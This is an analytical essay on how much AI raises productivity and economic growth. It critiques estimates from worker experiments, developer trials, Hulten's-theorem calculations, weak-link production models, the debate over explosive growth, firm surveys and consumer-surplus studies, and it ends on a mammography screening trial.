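Merali's headline result for access is an 81 per cent rise in basic earnings per minute. This doesn't mean that people worked almost twice as fast, since the average time per task fell only from about 27 minutes to 25, a difference that could be due to chance. A few very fast workers can raise average earnings per minute a lot, even if the average time doesn't change. For example, if two people each take 25 minutes over a $15 task, they earn $0.60 a minute. If AI lets one of them finish in 5 minutes while the other takes 45, the average time is still 25 minutes, but average earnings per minute rise to $1.67. The size of Merali's result also depends on how one adjusts for the mix of tasks. Without any adjustment, the rise is 50 per cent.

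To estimate the effect of capability, Merali compared how long people took with the release date of the model they used. Each year of progress was associated with about 8 per cent less time. However, he included the people who had no AI, about a third of the total, and treated them as if they had a model released in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The estimate therefore mixes the effect of having AI with the effect of having a better model. Suppose a third of workers have no AI, a third have a model released a year after that date and a third have one released two years after it. If both models save 10 per cent of the time, a line fitted to all three groups would show time falling by 5 per cent a year, although the newer model is no better than the older one.

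The grades give some reason to think this happened. When the no-AI group is included in the same way, grades on analytical tasks rise by about 0.4 points per year of model progress. Among people who had a model, grades didn't rise with the model's training compute. The two comparisons measure progress differently, one by date and the other by compute, but a trend that came mainly from having access to a model would produce this pattern.

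### How Merali divided the credit

To get the 56 per cent share that he credits to compute, Merali started from the monthly trend, a fall of 0.0069 in the natural logarithm of time, and multiplied it by 12 for the yearly total:

12 × 0.0069 = 0.083

He then looked only at people with a model and found that the logarithm of time fell by 0.0608 for each tenfold increase in compute. Training compute grew about 6.2-fold a year over the period, which is 0.79 of a tenfold increase, so compute's contribution was

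0.79 × 0.0608 = 0.048

Subtracting 0.048 from 0.083 leaves 0.035 for methods. By these figures, compute's share is 58 per cent. The paper's closing discussion also has 58 per cent, but its abstract has 56.

The estimate for compute is too imprecise to support either figure. Its standard error is 0.0593, almost as large as the estimate, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 16 per cent less time to 6 per cent more for each tenfold increase in compute. Even if the yearly total were exactly right, compute's share could be anything from below zero to well over 100 per cent.

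The two parts of the subtraction also come from different groups of people. The yearly total includes people without AI, so it contains some of the access effect, which is then counted as a benefit of methods. The estimate for compute is probably too high, because it doesn't compare models of the same age and so includes some of the benefit of newer methods. Merali's 56 per cent therefore adds very little to the other estimates of how much progress comes from compute.

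The table converts his results for time into elasticities.

| Experiment | Time saved with 10 times the compute | Elasticity of time to compute | Time saved with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translators, from seconds | 12.3% | −0.057 | 23% |
| Translators, from the logarithm of time | 8.9% | −0.041 | 17% |
| Consultants, analysts and managers | 5.9% | −0.026 | 11% |

All three are small, and the last could easily be zero. They measure how long a person takes to do a short task with a chatbot, which is only one part of the value link.

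### Tools and the human in the middle

The time taken fell by 10.7 per cent a year on analytical tasks but only 4.8 per cent on tasks that required tools such as spreadsheets or email. This gap mostly disappeared when Merali adjusted for the workers' backgrounds and their familiarity with AI, which changed the rates to 10.5 and 9.6 per cent. The evidence is stronger that access to any AI helped more with analytical tasks, where it raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute, compared with $0.34 on tasks that needed tools. But the models couldn't use the tools themselves, so this difference is a poor guide to the agents of 2026, which can.

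Merali's most surprising result is that people using AI produced work of about the same quality whichever model they had. Their grades on the analytical tasks averaged about 4.3 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for people without AI. Merali also gave these tasks to the models alone and had the same kind of experts grade the answers. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the models' average grade by half a point, and the best scored more than 6. People using AI improved on the weakest models' answers but made the strongest models' answers worse.

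A grade of 5 doubled participants' pay, so they had good reason to submit the best answer they could. Perhaps they didn't recognise how good the model's answer was, or felt that they ought to rewrite it. They may also have given the model only part of the task, whereas Merali gave it everything. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but the effect of more compute depends on it. If people only need to learn when to trust the model, quality could rise quickly without any more compute. If they keep rewriting good answers, more compute will improve the work only once the model does it without them.

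The translators' grades rose with compute, so this ceiling doesn't apply to all work. A translator can compare the model's translation with the original line by line, which may make a good translation easier to recognise than good business advice.

In May 2025 Merali registered a trial with 16 models and five professions, which were the three in his December paper plus solicitors and software engineers. The registry lists no results, and the December paper has none for the two extra professions. That paper cites the registration number of the translator experiment, whose public entry describes only translation, so outsiders can't tell which of the paper's analyses Merali planned in advance. He is now assembling a standing panel of professionals to repeat the same tasks whenever a major model comes out, which would provide the many more models needed for the elasticity estimate.

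### METR's trials with programmers

METR instead asked experienced open-source developers to list jobs they meant to do on their own projects, then randomly decided for each job whether they could use AI. In the first trial, with the tools of February to June 2025, 16 developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Fortune reported at the time that they had expected AI to make them faster.

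The result became famous but is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the original developers took 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and the new ones took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero.

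METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger, because by then many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take the developer 20 hours alone.

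If developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up, a trial can understate the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20 per cent. If the developer withholds two of the four, AI helps with two of the remaining eight, and the trial measures a saving of 12.5 per cent. Randomisation can't correct this, because it only makes the comparison fair among the tasks that developers submit.

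*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks that developers had predicted would be substantially quicker with AI. Developers could therefore identify, at least roughly, the tasks where AI helped most, which are the tasks they had most reason to withhold from the experiment.

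The two trials can't show how much of the change from 19 per cent slower to 18 per cent faster came from better models, because the randomisation took place within each trial, not between them. By the second trial, the developers also had more practice with AI and were choosing different tasks. Some were running several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR called its new data only very weak evidence about the size of the change and began redesigning the study. One option is to give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop developers from withholding the ones where AI helps most.

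### From more code to finished software

Estimates without a control group tend to be much larger. Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 of its own conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken without it. The estimated time saving averaged about 80 per cent. This figure leaves out the time people spent checking and correcting the work, and Anthropic notes that randomised trials have usually found smaller savings. On software jobs with recorded times, Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, slightly below the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates.

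Company records can cover a longer period than an experiment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief ordered a doubling of output with AI, measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before accepting. Active developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

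Some of that increase would have happened anyway. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with co-workers' output in the same months. They attribute a 1.46-fold rise to AI by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14 to 18 per cent, and neither estimate is clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The company had a lot of new code and an unlimited budget for AI tools, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

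Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, and the gain grew over the following months. The later growth could be because developers got better at using AI or because AI improved, since Anthropic released three major models during the study. He and colleagues tried to separate the two by looking for jumps in output after each release. As a check, they looked for a jump in August 2025, when there was no release, and found one just as large. They concluded that they couldn't use their data to separate the effect of practice from the effect of better models.

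Connecting the gain to compute requires knowing what caused it. If the cause was practice, other companies could achieve the same gain with existing models, but if it was better models, further gains depend on further progress. Heavier use of inference compute is another possible cause. Spending per developer on Claude Code, the main tool, rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests rose only about 1.7-fold.

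Most of the burden fell on code reviewers. The company's pull requests tripled but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each handled twice as many on average. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed automatically grew from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though that measure wouldn't detect code that works now but will be hard to maintain.

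Pull requests are still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, from the first line of code to the release of a finished version. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. The table shows developers' output after they adopted all three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

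| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the people who must review, combine or approve the previous stage's work at each stage, because AI speeds up those steps much less. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, which makes each a very poor substitute for the other. If the two have equal weight at a stage, doubling AI's output raises the stage's output by 21 per cent, and even unlimited AI raises it by only 26 per cent.

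*GATE* assumes a much looser bottleneck, with a substitution parameter of −0.65, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6. The new estimate doesn't refute that value, because *GATE*'s applies to tasks across the whole economy and the new one to the stages of one product. It does show how tight a bottleneck can be in the occupation where AI is most advanced.

This study comes closer than most to measuring capability, because it covers several generations of tools. The cumulative effect on commits grew from 40 per cent with automatic completion to 140 per cent with the first kind of agent and 180 per cent with both kinds. Demirer and colleagues also found that the effects followed the timing of major model launches. But each generation changed how people used AI as well as how capable it was, and developers chose when to adopt the tools.

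Releases are also an imperfect measure of finished work because they vary in size. A developer who publishes 30 per cent more of them might also be putting more into each one. The data come mostly from public projects and leave out much of the software that companies write for their own use.

Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at whether people used the new software. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less sharply on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. Many of the extra apps may not be very good, or people may need more time to discover them, but it isn't yet possible to tell which from the data.

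## How do gains on tasks turn into growth of the whole economy?

Even a perfect estimate of how much AI helps translators or programmers wouldn't show what it does for the economy, since most people have other jobs. Economists usually bridge the gap with a rule called Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978:

percentage rise in productivity = share of output that goes on the affected tasks × average percentage cost saving

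Suppose an economy produces $100 a year and spends $5 of it on bookkeeping. Software that cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 20 per cent frees $1 worth of labour and equipment for other uses, so the economy can produce about 1 per cent more. This estimate doesn't require knowing who uses the bookkeeping or what for. In a competitive economy, prices reflect what a little more of each thing is worth, so the freed labour and equipment add about $1 of output wherever they are used.

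### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied this rule to AI in a paper he had first circulated in 2024. Four numbers go into the calculation:

- 19.9 per cent, the share of tasks that AI could affect
- 23 per cent, the fraction of those tasks that firms would find it profitable to hand to AI within ten years, which comes from research on computer vision
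- 27 per cent, the average saving in labour costs, from early studies of call-centre workers and people doing writing tasks
- 0.57, labour's share of the cost of the affected tasks.

Multiplying them gives

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007

so AI would raise productivity by about 0.7 per cent over a decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. That would barely change the outlook. According to the newsletter article *AI's phony war?*, the US Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both project economic growth of under 2 per cent a year for the next decade, and even the relatively optimistic Goldman Sachs expects only slightly more than 2.

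### How Merali gets 20 per cent

Merali applied the same rule to results from his experiment on consultants, data analysts and managers, and calculated a gain of about 20 per cent over a decade. He kept Acemoglu's 19.9 per cent and 0.57 but changed the other two inputs.

He dropped the 23 per cent, on the grounds that running a model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wages. He also replaced the 27 per cent with a much larger number. People with AI earned 81.3 per cent more per minute in his experiment, so he treated them as 1.813 times as productive. He then assumed that better models would cut the time per task by another 8 per cent a year, and took the fifth year as typical of the decade. By then tasks would take 0.92^5, or 66 per cent, of the present time, and 1.813 / 0.66 is about 2.75, a productivity boost of 175 per cent. The result is

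0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199

This is 28 times Acemoglu's figure. Dropping the 23 per cent multiplies the figure by 4.3, and using the new productivity number multiplies it by 6.5.

Much of the second factor arises because Merali put a productivity *boost* into Hulten's theorem, which multiplies the share of output by a cost *saving*. Someone who is 2.75 times as productive needs 36 per cent of the time to do the same work, so the saving is 64 per cent. The saving can't exceed 100 per cent, however large the boost. With 64 per cent in the formula, Merali's assumptions give a gain of 7.2 per cent, and whether to include the 23 per cent becomes the most important difference between the two economists.

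| Inputs | Gain over a decade |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 0.7% |
| Acemoglu's, with AI profitable for every exposed task | 3.1% |
| Merali's, as published | 19.9% |
| Merali's, with the boost converted into a cost saving | 7.2% |
| The same, starting from the fall in average time per task | 4.4% |
| Merali's converted saving, with Acemoglu's 23 per cent put back | 1.7% |

The 81 per cent is a poor starting point because average time per task fell only from about 27 minutes to 25, which is why the fifth row is included. The 8 per cent a year is also doubtful because it includes some of the access effect.

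Merali has a good argument against using the 23 per cent as a measure of cost, since a chatbot is far cheaper to set up than a custom vision system. But a low price doesn't mean people use the tool. Korinek and colleagues estimated that in mid-2026 people used AI only about 10 per cent of the times they did tasks it affects, so the calculation should include some fraction well below 1 for now. Merali had extrapolated a gain of at least 6.9 per cent over a decade from his earlier experiment with translators.

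### Where the rule breaks down

Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes. As a task gets cheaper, its share of spending changes, but the theorem is still applied with the old share. Merali notes that his calculation also assumes a fixed task structure and ignores knock-on effects on the rest of the economy.

The formula also values new products at zero, because a product that doesn't exist yet has no share of spending. Someone applying it in 1990 would have counted cheaper landline calls but no smartphones. In Hindustan Times' *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists*, the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Acemoglu's model produces small gains because it assumes AI won't do anything new. He is right about the assumption, but it isn't clear how much it matters. The recent surge of new apps has come with hardly any extra use, which suggests that new products can be worth very little.

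Faster research is probably the most important exception, because it can raise growth year after year instead of raising output once. Suppose an economy spends 3 per cent of its output on research, which produces all of its 1 per cent annual productivity growth. If AI makes research 20 per cent cheaper, the theorem gives a one-off gain of 0.6 per cent. But with the same research budget, the economy could do 25 per cent more research. If discoveries rose in proportion, productivity would grow by 1.25 per cent a year. After 20 years it would be 5 per cent higher than otherwise, and the gap would still be growing.

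Discoveries tend to get harder to make, which works against this. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI research could overcome that difficulty and keep accelerating without more people or chips only if each one-point rise in capability on the Epoch index made the research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the gain per point since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent, and rising. That estimate applies only to research on AI. Medicine and materials science also need trials and experiments, which a better model can't simply speed up by the same amount.

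### Weak links

When an economy needs several kinds of work together, the kinds that AI can't do limit total output. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes an imaginary economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. AI makes writing a hundred times as fast but doesn't speed up construction. Because think-pieces can't replace buildings, the economy might only double.

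Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). For two equally important groups of tasks, with quantities X and Z, output is

Y = (½X^ρ + ½Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, says how easily more of one group makes up for less of the other. At σ = 0 the economy needs the two in fixed proportions, and as σ becomes very large they become interchangeable. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to

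Y = 2 / (1/X + 1/Z)

Let X and Z both start at 1, and let AI do more and more of X while Z stays the same.

| Quantity of X | Output | Share of spending that goes on X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited (half of all tasks are free) | 2.00 | 0% |

If half the tasks in the economy became free, output would double and then stop growing. If everyone who used to do those tasks moved to the remaining ones, the amount of those done would double too, and output would reach four times its original level, but it would still stop growing there.

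The last column shows why Hulten's theorem goes wrong. Going from 10 to 100 units of X cuts its unit cost by 90 per cent. Using X's original 50 per cent share of spending, the theorem would predict a 45 per cent rise in output. The actual rise is 9 per cent, because by then the economy spends very little on X. Better performance on the *same* tasks therefore eventually adds almost nothing, and AI has to take on further tasks to keep up k, the elasticity of value to compute.

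The limit depends heavily on σ. If half the tasks become free and nobody changes jobs, output rises at most 1.26-fold when σ is 0.25, the value that Demirer and colleagues estimated for AI and human effort in software. It rises at most 2.9-fold at *GATE*'s value of about 0.6 (less if capital also runs short) and 16-fold at 0.8. There is no limit when σ is 1 or above. Little direct evidence is known on which value suits AI and the rest of the economy.

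Merali's inputs can go into the same function. The affected tasks make up 11.3 per cent of costs (0.199 × 0.57) and become 2.75 times as productive. Output then rises by 7.8 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 12.2 per cent if it is 1. The function gives his figure of 19.9 per cent only if σ is infinite, meaning that people would accept extra consultants' reports in place of anything else they buy. At σ = 0.5, output would rise by only 12.8 per cent even if those tasks became free.

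Weak links limit output less as AI takes over more tasks. With σ at 0.5 and workers staying in their current tasks, output can rise to at most 1 / (1 − f) times its starting level, where f is the share of tasks that AI does for free. That multiple is 2 when AI does half of all tasks, 10 when it does 90 per cent, and 100 when it does 99 per cent. Two forecasters who agree about weak links can therefore make very different forecasts if one expects AI to stall at half the tasks and the other expects it to do nearly all of them.

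### The dispute over double-digit growth

Even if there is a limit to how far automation can raise output, the economy can grow quickly until it reaches that limit. An economy that triples its output through automation grows by 20 per cent a year if this takes six years, and by 3.7 per cent a year if it takes 30.

For this reason, Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend starting with levels, by asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, and only then working out the growth rate. The table shows the conversion for several rates that come up in the debate.

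| Annual growth | Size of the economy after 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times |

The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas describe themselves as extremely bullish about AI's capabilities, but they regard growth above 10 per cent as extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline, with enormous uncertainty. They are responding to people such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 per cent a year. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30 per cent or more, and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic advises people to think about economic doublings in the 2030s.

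The case for very fast growth is stronger than it seems from those numbers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) describe three mechanisms that could produce it. An economy can use its output to build more AI workers, which it can't do with people. The AI workforce could also grow very quickly, and automation could raise output greatly in a short period.

The first of these is the main one. Normally, an economy that keeps adding machines runs short of people to use them, so each new machine adds less. Suppose instead that machines, chips and robots need no workers, each dollar's worth produces 50 cents of output a year, their owners reinvest half of that output, and a tenth of the equipment wears out each year. The stock of equipment then grows by 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.15, or 15 per cent a year, and output grows at the same rate for as long as those figures hold. Moll and Imas agree that a textbook growth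 model produces explosive growth once capital replaces labour like this. Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation, and found that none decisively ruled out a roughly tenfold acceleration in growth.

Epoch AI was surprised that growth took off so early in its *GATE* simulations. At the default settings, growth could exceed 20 per cent a year with only 30 per cent of tasks automated, but growth above 30 per cent required automating 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. These results matter for the argument about weak links because *GATE* includes them.

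Moll and Imas reply that such models need several assumptions to hold at once:

1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People go on spending heavily on the things AI has made cheap, rather than on messy jobs, human relationships or scarce physical inputs.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
5. AI automates research, so technology advances explosively.

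*GATE* builds in much of this, because its planner uses AI wherever it pays, without delay, and never faces a shortage of customers or a cyberattack. Its 20 per cent therefore shows what happens if most of the list is true, and isn't evidence that the list is true. But *GATE* holds technology outside AI fixed, so it reaches 20 per cent without the full version of the fifth assumption. Explosive growth may therefore depend on fewer assumptions than Moll and Imas suggest.

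The disagreement seems to be about the first two assumptions. A robot that could build houses, care for patients and repair pipes would remove most of the weak links, and a capable enough AI would arguably design it. But somebody would still have to build the factories, get permits and replace equipment that still works, all within about a decade. The Foundation for American Innovation considers the reports on explosive growth useful as thought experiments but limited in method. That seems fair, because the models mostly show what would follow from full automation.

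Most forecasters side with Moll and Imas. A 2026 survey led by Ezra Karger, summarised in Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, asked 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI and AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public about three scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the moderate scenario, the typical forecast in each group was that AI would add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. In the rapid scenario, the AI specialists were the only group whose typical forecast was for growth above 4 per cent, though individuals in other groups may also have expected this. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the fastest scenarios in an expert survey would bring growth not seen since the Second World War.

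*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet between some of the participants in the dispute. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if US output per person, adjusted for inflation, rises at least 15 per cent above its previous peak within a year at any point up to the end of 2033. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. Because growth is measured from the previous peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The terms exclude AI systems from the population.

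The odds imply a probability of 20 per cent. MacAskill's side should accept the bet if they think the probability is higher, and Moll's side if they think it is lower, so 20 per cent isn't a shared estimate. The outcome won't settle the whole dispute either. If the economy grew by 10 per cent every year until 2033, Moll would win the bet but be wrong about the baseline.

### What firms and the statistics show

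Gains on tasks are not yet turning into growth of the whole economy. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 per cent of their firms were actively using AI. ITPro reports that the share ranged from 59 per cent in Australia to 78 per cent in the US. Yet 89 per cent of firms reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years, and over 90 per cent reported none on employment, according to People Matters.

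More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but the average was only 1.5 hours a week. If AI cuts the time a task takes by 27 per cent, the work done in those 1.5 hours would otherwise have taken about two. The saving is about half an hour, or 1.4 per cent of a 40-hour week. Few firms could distinguish an effect of that size from normal fluctuations in business, and the executives are also reporting impressions rather than measurements.

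The same executives expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years, while reducing employment by 0.7 per cent. Employees expect employment to rise by 0.5 per cent. If productivity kept growing at the rate executives expect for a decade, the gain would be nearly 5 per cent, about seven times Acemoglu's estimate but a small fraction of what Amodei envisions.

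The official US figures look better at first sight. Output per hour in businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output per hour has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019.

But a single quarter is very noisy. Productivity rose 2.1 per cent from a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics release *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is no faster than the average since 2019, although AI has improved enormously since then. The pickup in growth also began before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had a small effect on aggregate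 productivity so far and that the recent pickup probably has earlier causes. They also find that AI use is growing rapidly, but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. Most of their analysis dates from June 2026, so it doesn't cover the latest models.

Statistics like these can't test an estimate as small as Acemoglu's. In March 2026 BLS revised its figures for hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which raised productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year. That correction is about three times the 0.07 points a year that Acemoglu expects from AI. But the statistics can rule out that AI is already adding several points a year.

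AI's effect might be easier to see in the industries that use it most. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity in that sector, which includes software and media, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. The timing alone doesn't show that AI is the cause. If a sector produces a twentieth of the economy's output, four extra percentage points of growth there add only 0.2 points to the growth of the whole economy.

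### Delay, mismeasurement or a weak link?

People often treat the small measured effect as a puzzle, given how good the models have become. It may not be one. Korinek and colleagues' figures for mid-2026 have AI affecting 14 per cent of tasks, with people using it 10 per cent of the time. If each use raised productivity by 35 per cent, the gain in their model's cautious scenario for 2030, the rise in total factor productivity so far would be

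0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0025

In this calculation, 0.30 is the natural logarithm of 1.35, and 0.6 is labour's share of income. The result is a gain of a quarter of one per cent since ChatGPT came out, which is too small to detect in the national statistics. The estimate of use is deliberately low, but tripling it would raise the total only to about 0.75 per cent. With so little use, even large gains on each task would have almost no visible effect on the whole economy.

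This favours delay as the main explanation for now, in line with the J-curve. In Global News' *AI is not adding to Canada's GDP*, the economist Joël Blit illustrates the delay with two booksellers. Barnes & Noble used the internet to keep better track of its stock, while Amazon used it to change how people buy books. If most firms still use AI the way Barnes & Noble used the internet, productivity could rise for years without more compute. Someone relating output to compute would then credit the newest models with gains that came from older ones.

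Mismeasurement probably plays a smaller part, and it can make AI's benefits look either smaller or larger than they are. IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) points out that firms often record the cost of training models and preparing data as a running expense rather than an investment, so the statistics miss part of what they are building. But GDP also includes the huge sums spent on data centres, which are not yet a benefit from AI. This spending adds less to GDP when the equipment is imported. Canada's purchases of computer equipment rose 28 per cent in the first half of 2026, but it imports three quarters of that equipment. Imports don't count towards GDP, so the boom has added roughly nothing to Canadian output, Global News reports.

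The amount of growth that could go unrecorded is also limited. Uncounted investment that stays the same from year to year hides no growth, however large it is. To hide one percentage point of US growth in a given year, unrecorded output would have to increase by 1 per cent of GDP, or about $300 billion, and it would have to increase by as much again the next year to hide another point.

Weak links are the hardest of the three to judge from national data, because growth is low both when AI is still spreading and when it has run into a bottleneck. The best evidence for weak links comes from software, where AI is already heavily used and a 180 per cent rise in coding activity brought only 30 per cent more releases. If other industries follow the same pattern, wider adoption will add less to growth than expected.

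Verschuere and Cameron (2026), in *What Economists Are Missing About AI*, argue that forecasts differ so much partly because economists focus on what AI can do today instead of how fast it spreads and how much of each job it can eventually reach. Using their own model, they estimate a long-run gain in US output of about $2 trillion, or roughly 6 per cent of present GDP, and a loss of about 20 million jobs.

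As adoption rises, it should become easier to tell whether delay or weak links are holding back productivity growth. Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario for 2030 implies that productivity rises by about 3 per cent in four years, which is large enough to show up in the statistics. If AI use reaches the level in that scenario but productivity doesn't rise as implied, delay will no longer be a good explanation.

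## Does higher output measure the benefit to society?

Even if productivity rises as much as Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario implies, people could gain more or less than the increase in measured output. GDP values what an economy produces at the prices people pay, so it mostly leaves out free products. Suppose three people use a free chatbot that they value at $50, $10 and $2 a month. Their total benefit is $62 a month, and the chatbot adds nothing to GDP. If the company starts charging $8 a month, the third person stops using it. Monthly GDP rises by $16, but the total benefit, now shared between the company and two users, falls to $60.

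Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, points out that accidents and pollution can also raise GDP because people spend money on repairs and cleanup. If a family spends $200 of its savings to recover its files after an AI-assisted hack, GDP rises by $200, but the family gets back only what it already had.

### What people would accept to give up AI

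Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it. Economists can't infer it from prices when a product is free, so they ask people how much money they would accept to go without the product.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed 1,491 American users of generative AI in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. They asked whether each person would give up all AI tools for one month in exchange for a payment, which they drew at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. Nobody had to name a figure. The economists instead fitted a curve to the share of people who accepted each amount:

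share who accept p dollars = 1 / (1 + (m / p)^β)

Here m is the median, the payment that half of users would accept to give up AI, and β sets how quickly acceptance rises with the payment. In March 2026 the median was $11.48 a month and the mean was $124.50, which imply a β of about 0.41. On the fitted curve, about 27 per cent of users would give up AI for $1, and 17 per cent would refuse $500.

Multiplying the mean by 115 million users and 12 months gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year. That is a little under 0.6 per cent of US GDP, and more than twice the 0.25 per cent productivity gain implied by the mid-2026 figures for AI use at work.

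The total depends heavily on the people who value AI most. The survey can't show how far above $500 their valuations go, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues cap every valuation at $500. The same fitted curve gives very different totals with other caps.

| Highest valuation counted | Mean per user per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | about $65 | about $90 billion |
| $500 | $124.50 | $172 billion |
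| $1,000 | about $200 | about $280 billion |

With β below 1, the mean grows without limit as the cap rises. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their cap conservative, and it is for the valuations it cuts off. But the curve may overstate valuations below the cap, because only 12 per cent of people refused $500, fewer than it implies. The median doesn't depend on the cap, and it suggests that a typical user values AI at about the price of a cheap subscription.

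The payments were also hypothetical, and people may answer differently when they really have to give something up. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, similarly question whether people who say they favour human authors act on that preference. An earlier paper, *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (2018), gives the method some support by comparing it with experiments in which participants had to give up Facebook.

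Two problems would remain even if everyone answered accurately. Nearly half of the respondents use AI for work, and if it helps them earn more, part of their valuation is already in GDP. Adding the whole $172 billion to a forecast of output would count that part twice. The question is also about one person giving up AI while others keep it. A student might want $100 to give up chatbots partly because she would fall behind classmates who still had them. If the whole class gave them up, that part of her loss would disappear.

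For a forecast from compute, the survey has the same limitation as the trials that compare workers with and without AI. It doesn't measure how much money people would accept to go back to last year's model. The trend over time is a poor substitute. Between the two surveys, the mean valuation rose by 27 per cent from $98, and the total rose from $116 billion. Nguyen puts the total at $183 billion by July 2026, but this time the growth came from additional users, and the average valuation fell slightly even though the models kept improving. Newer users may get less out of AI than early ones, which would lower the average even if each person's valuation was rising.

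### Cancers found and illness prevented

In medicine, researchers can measure benefit without putting a price on it. The best evidence comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026). Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the high-risk mammograms and one read the rest.

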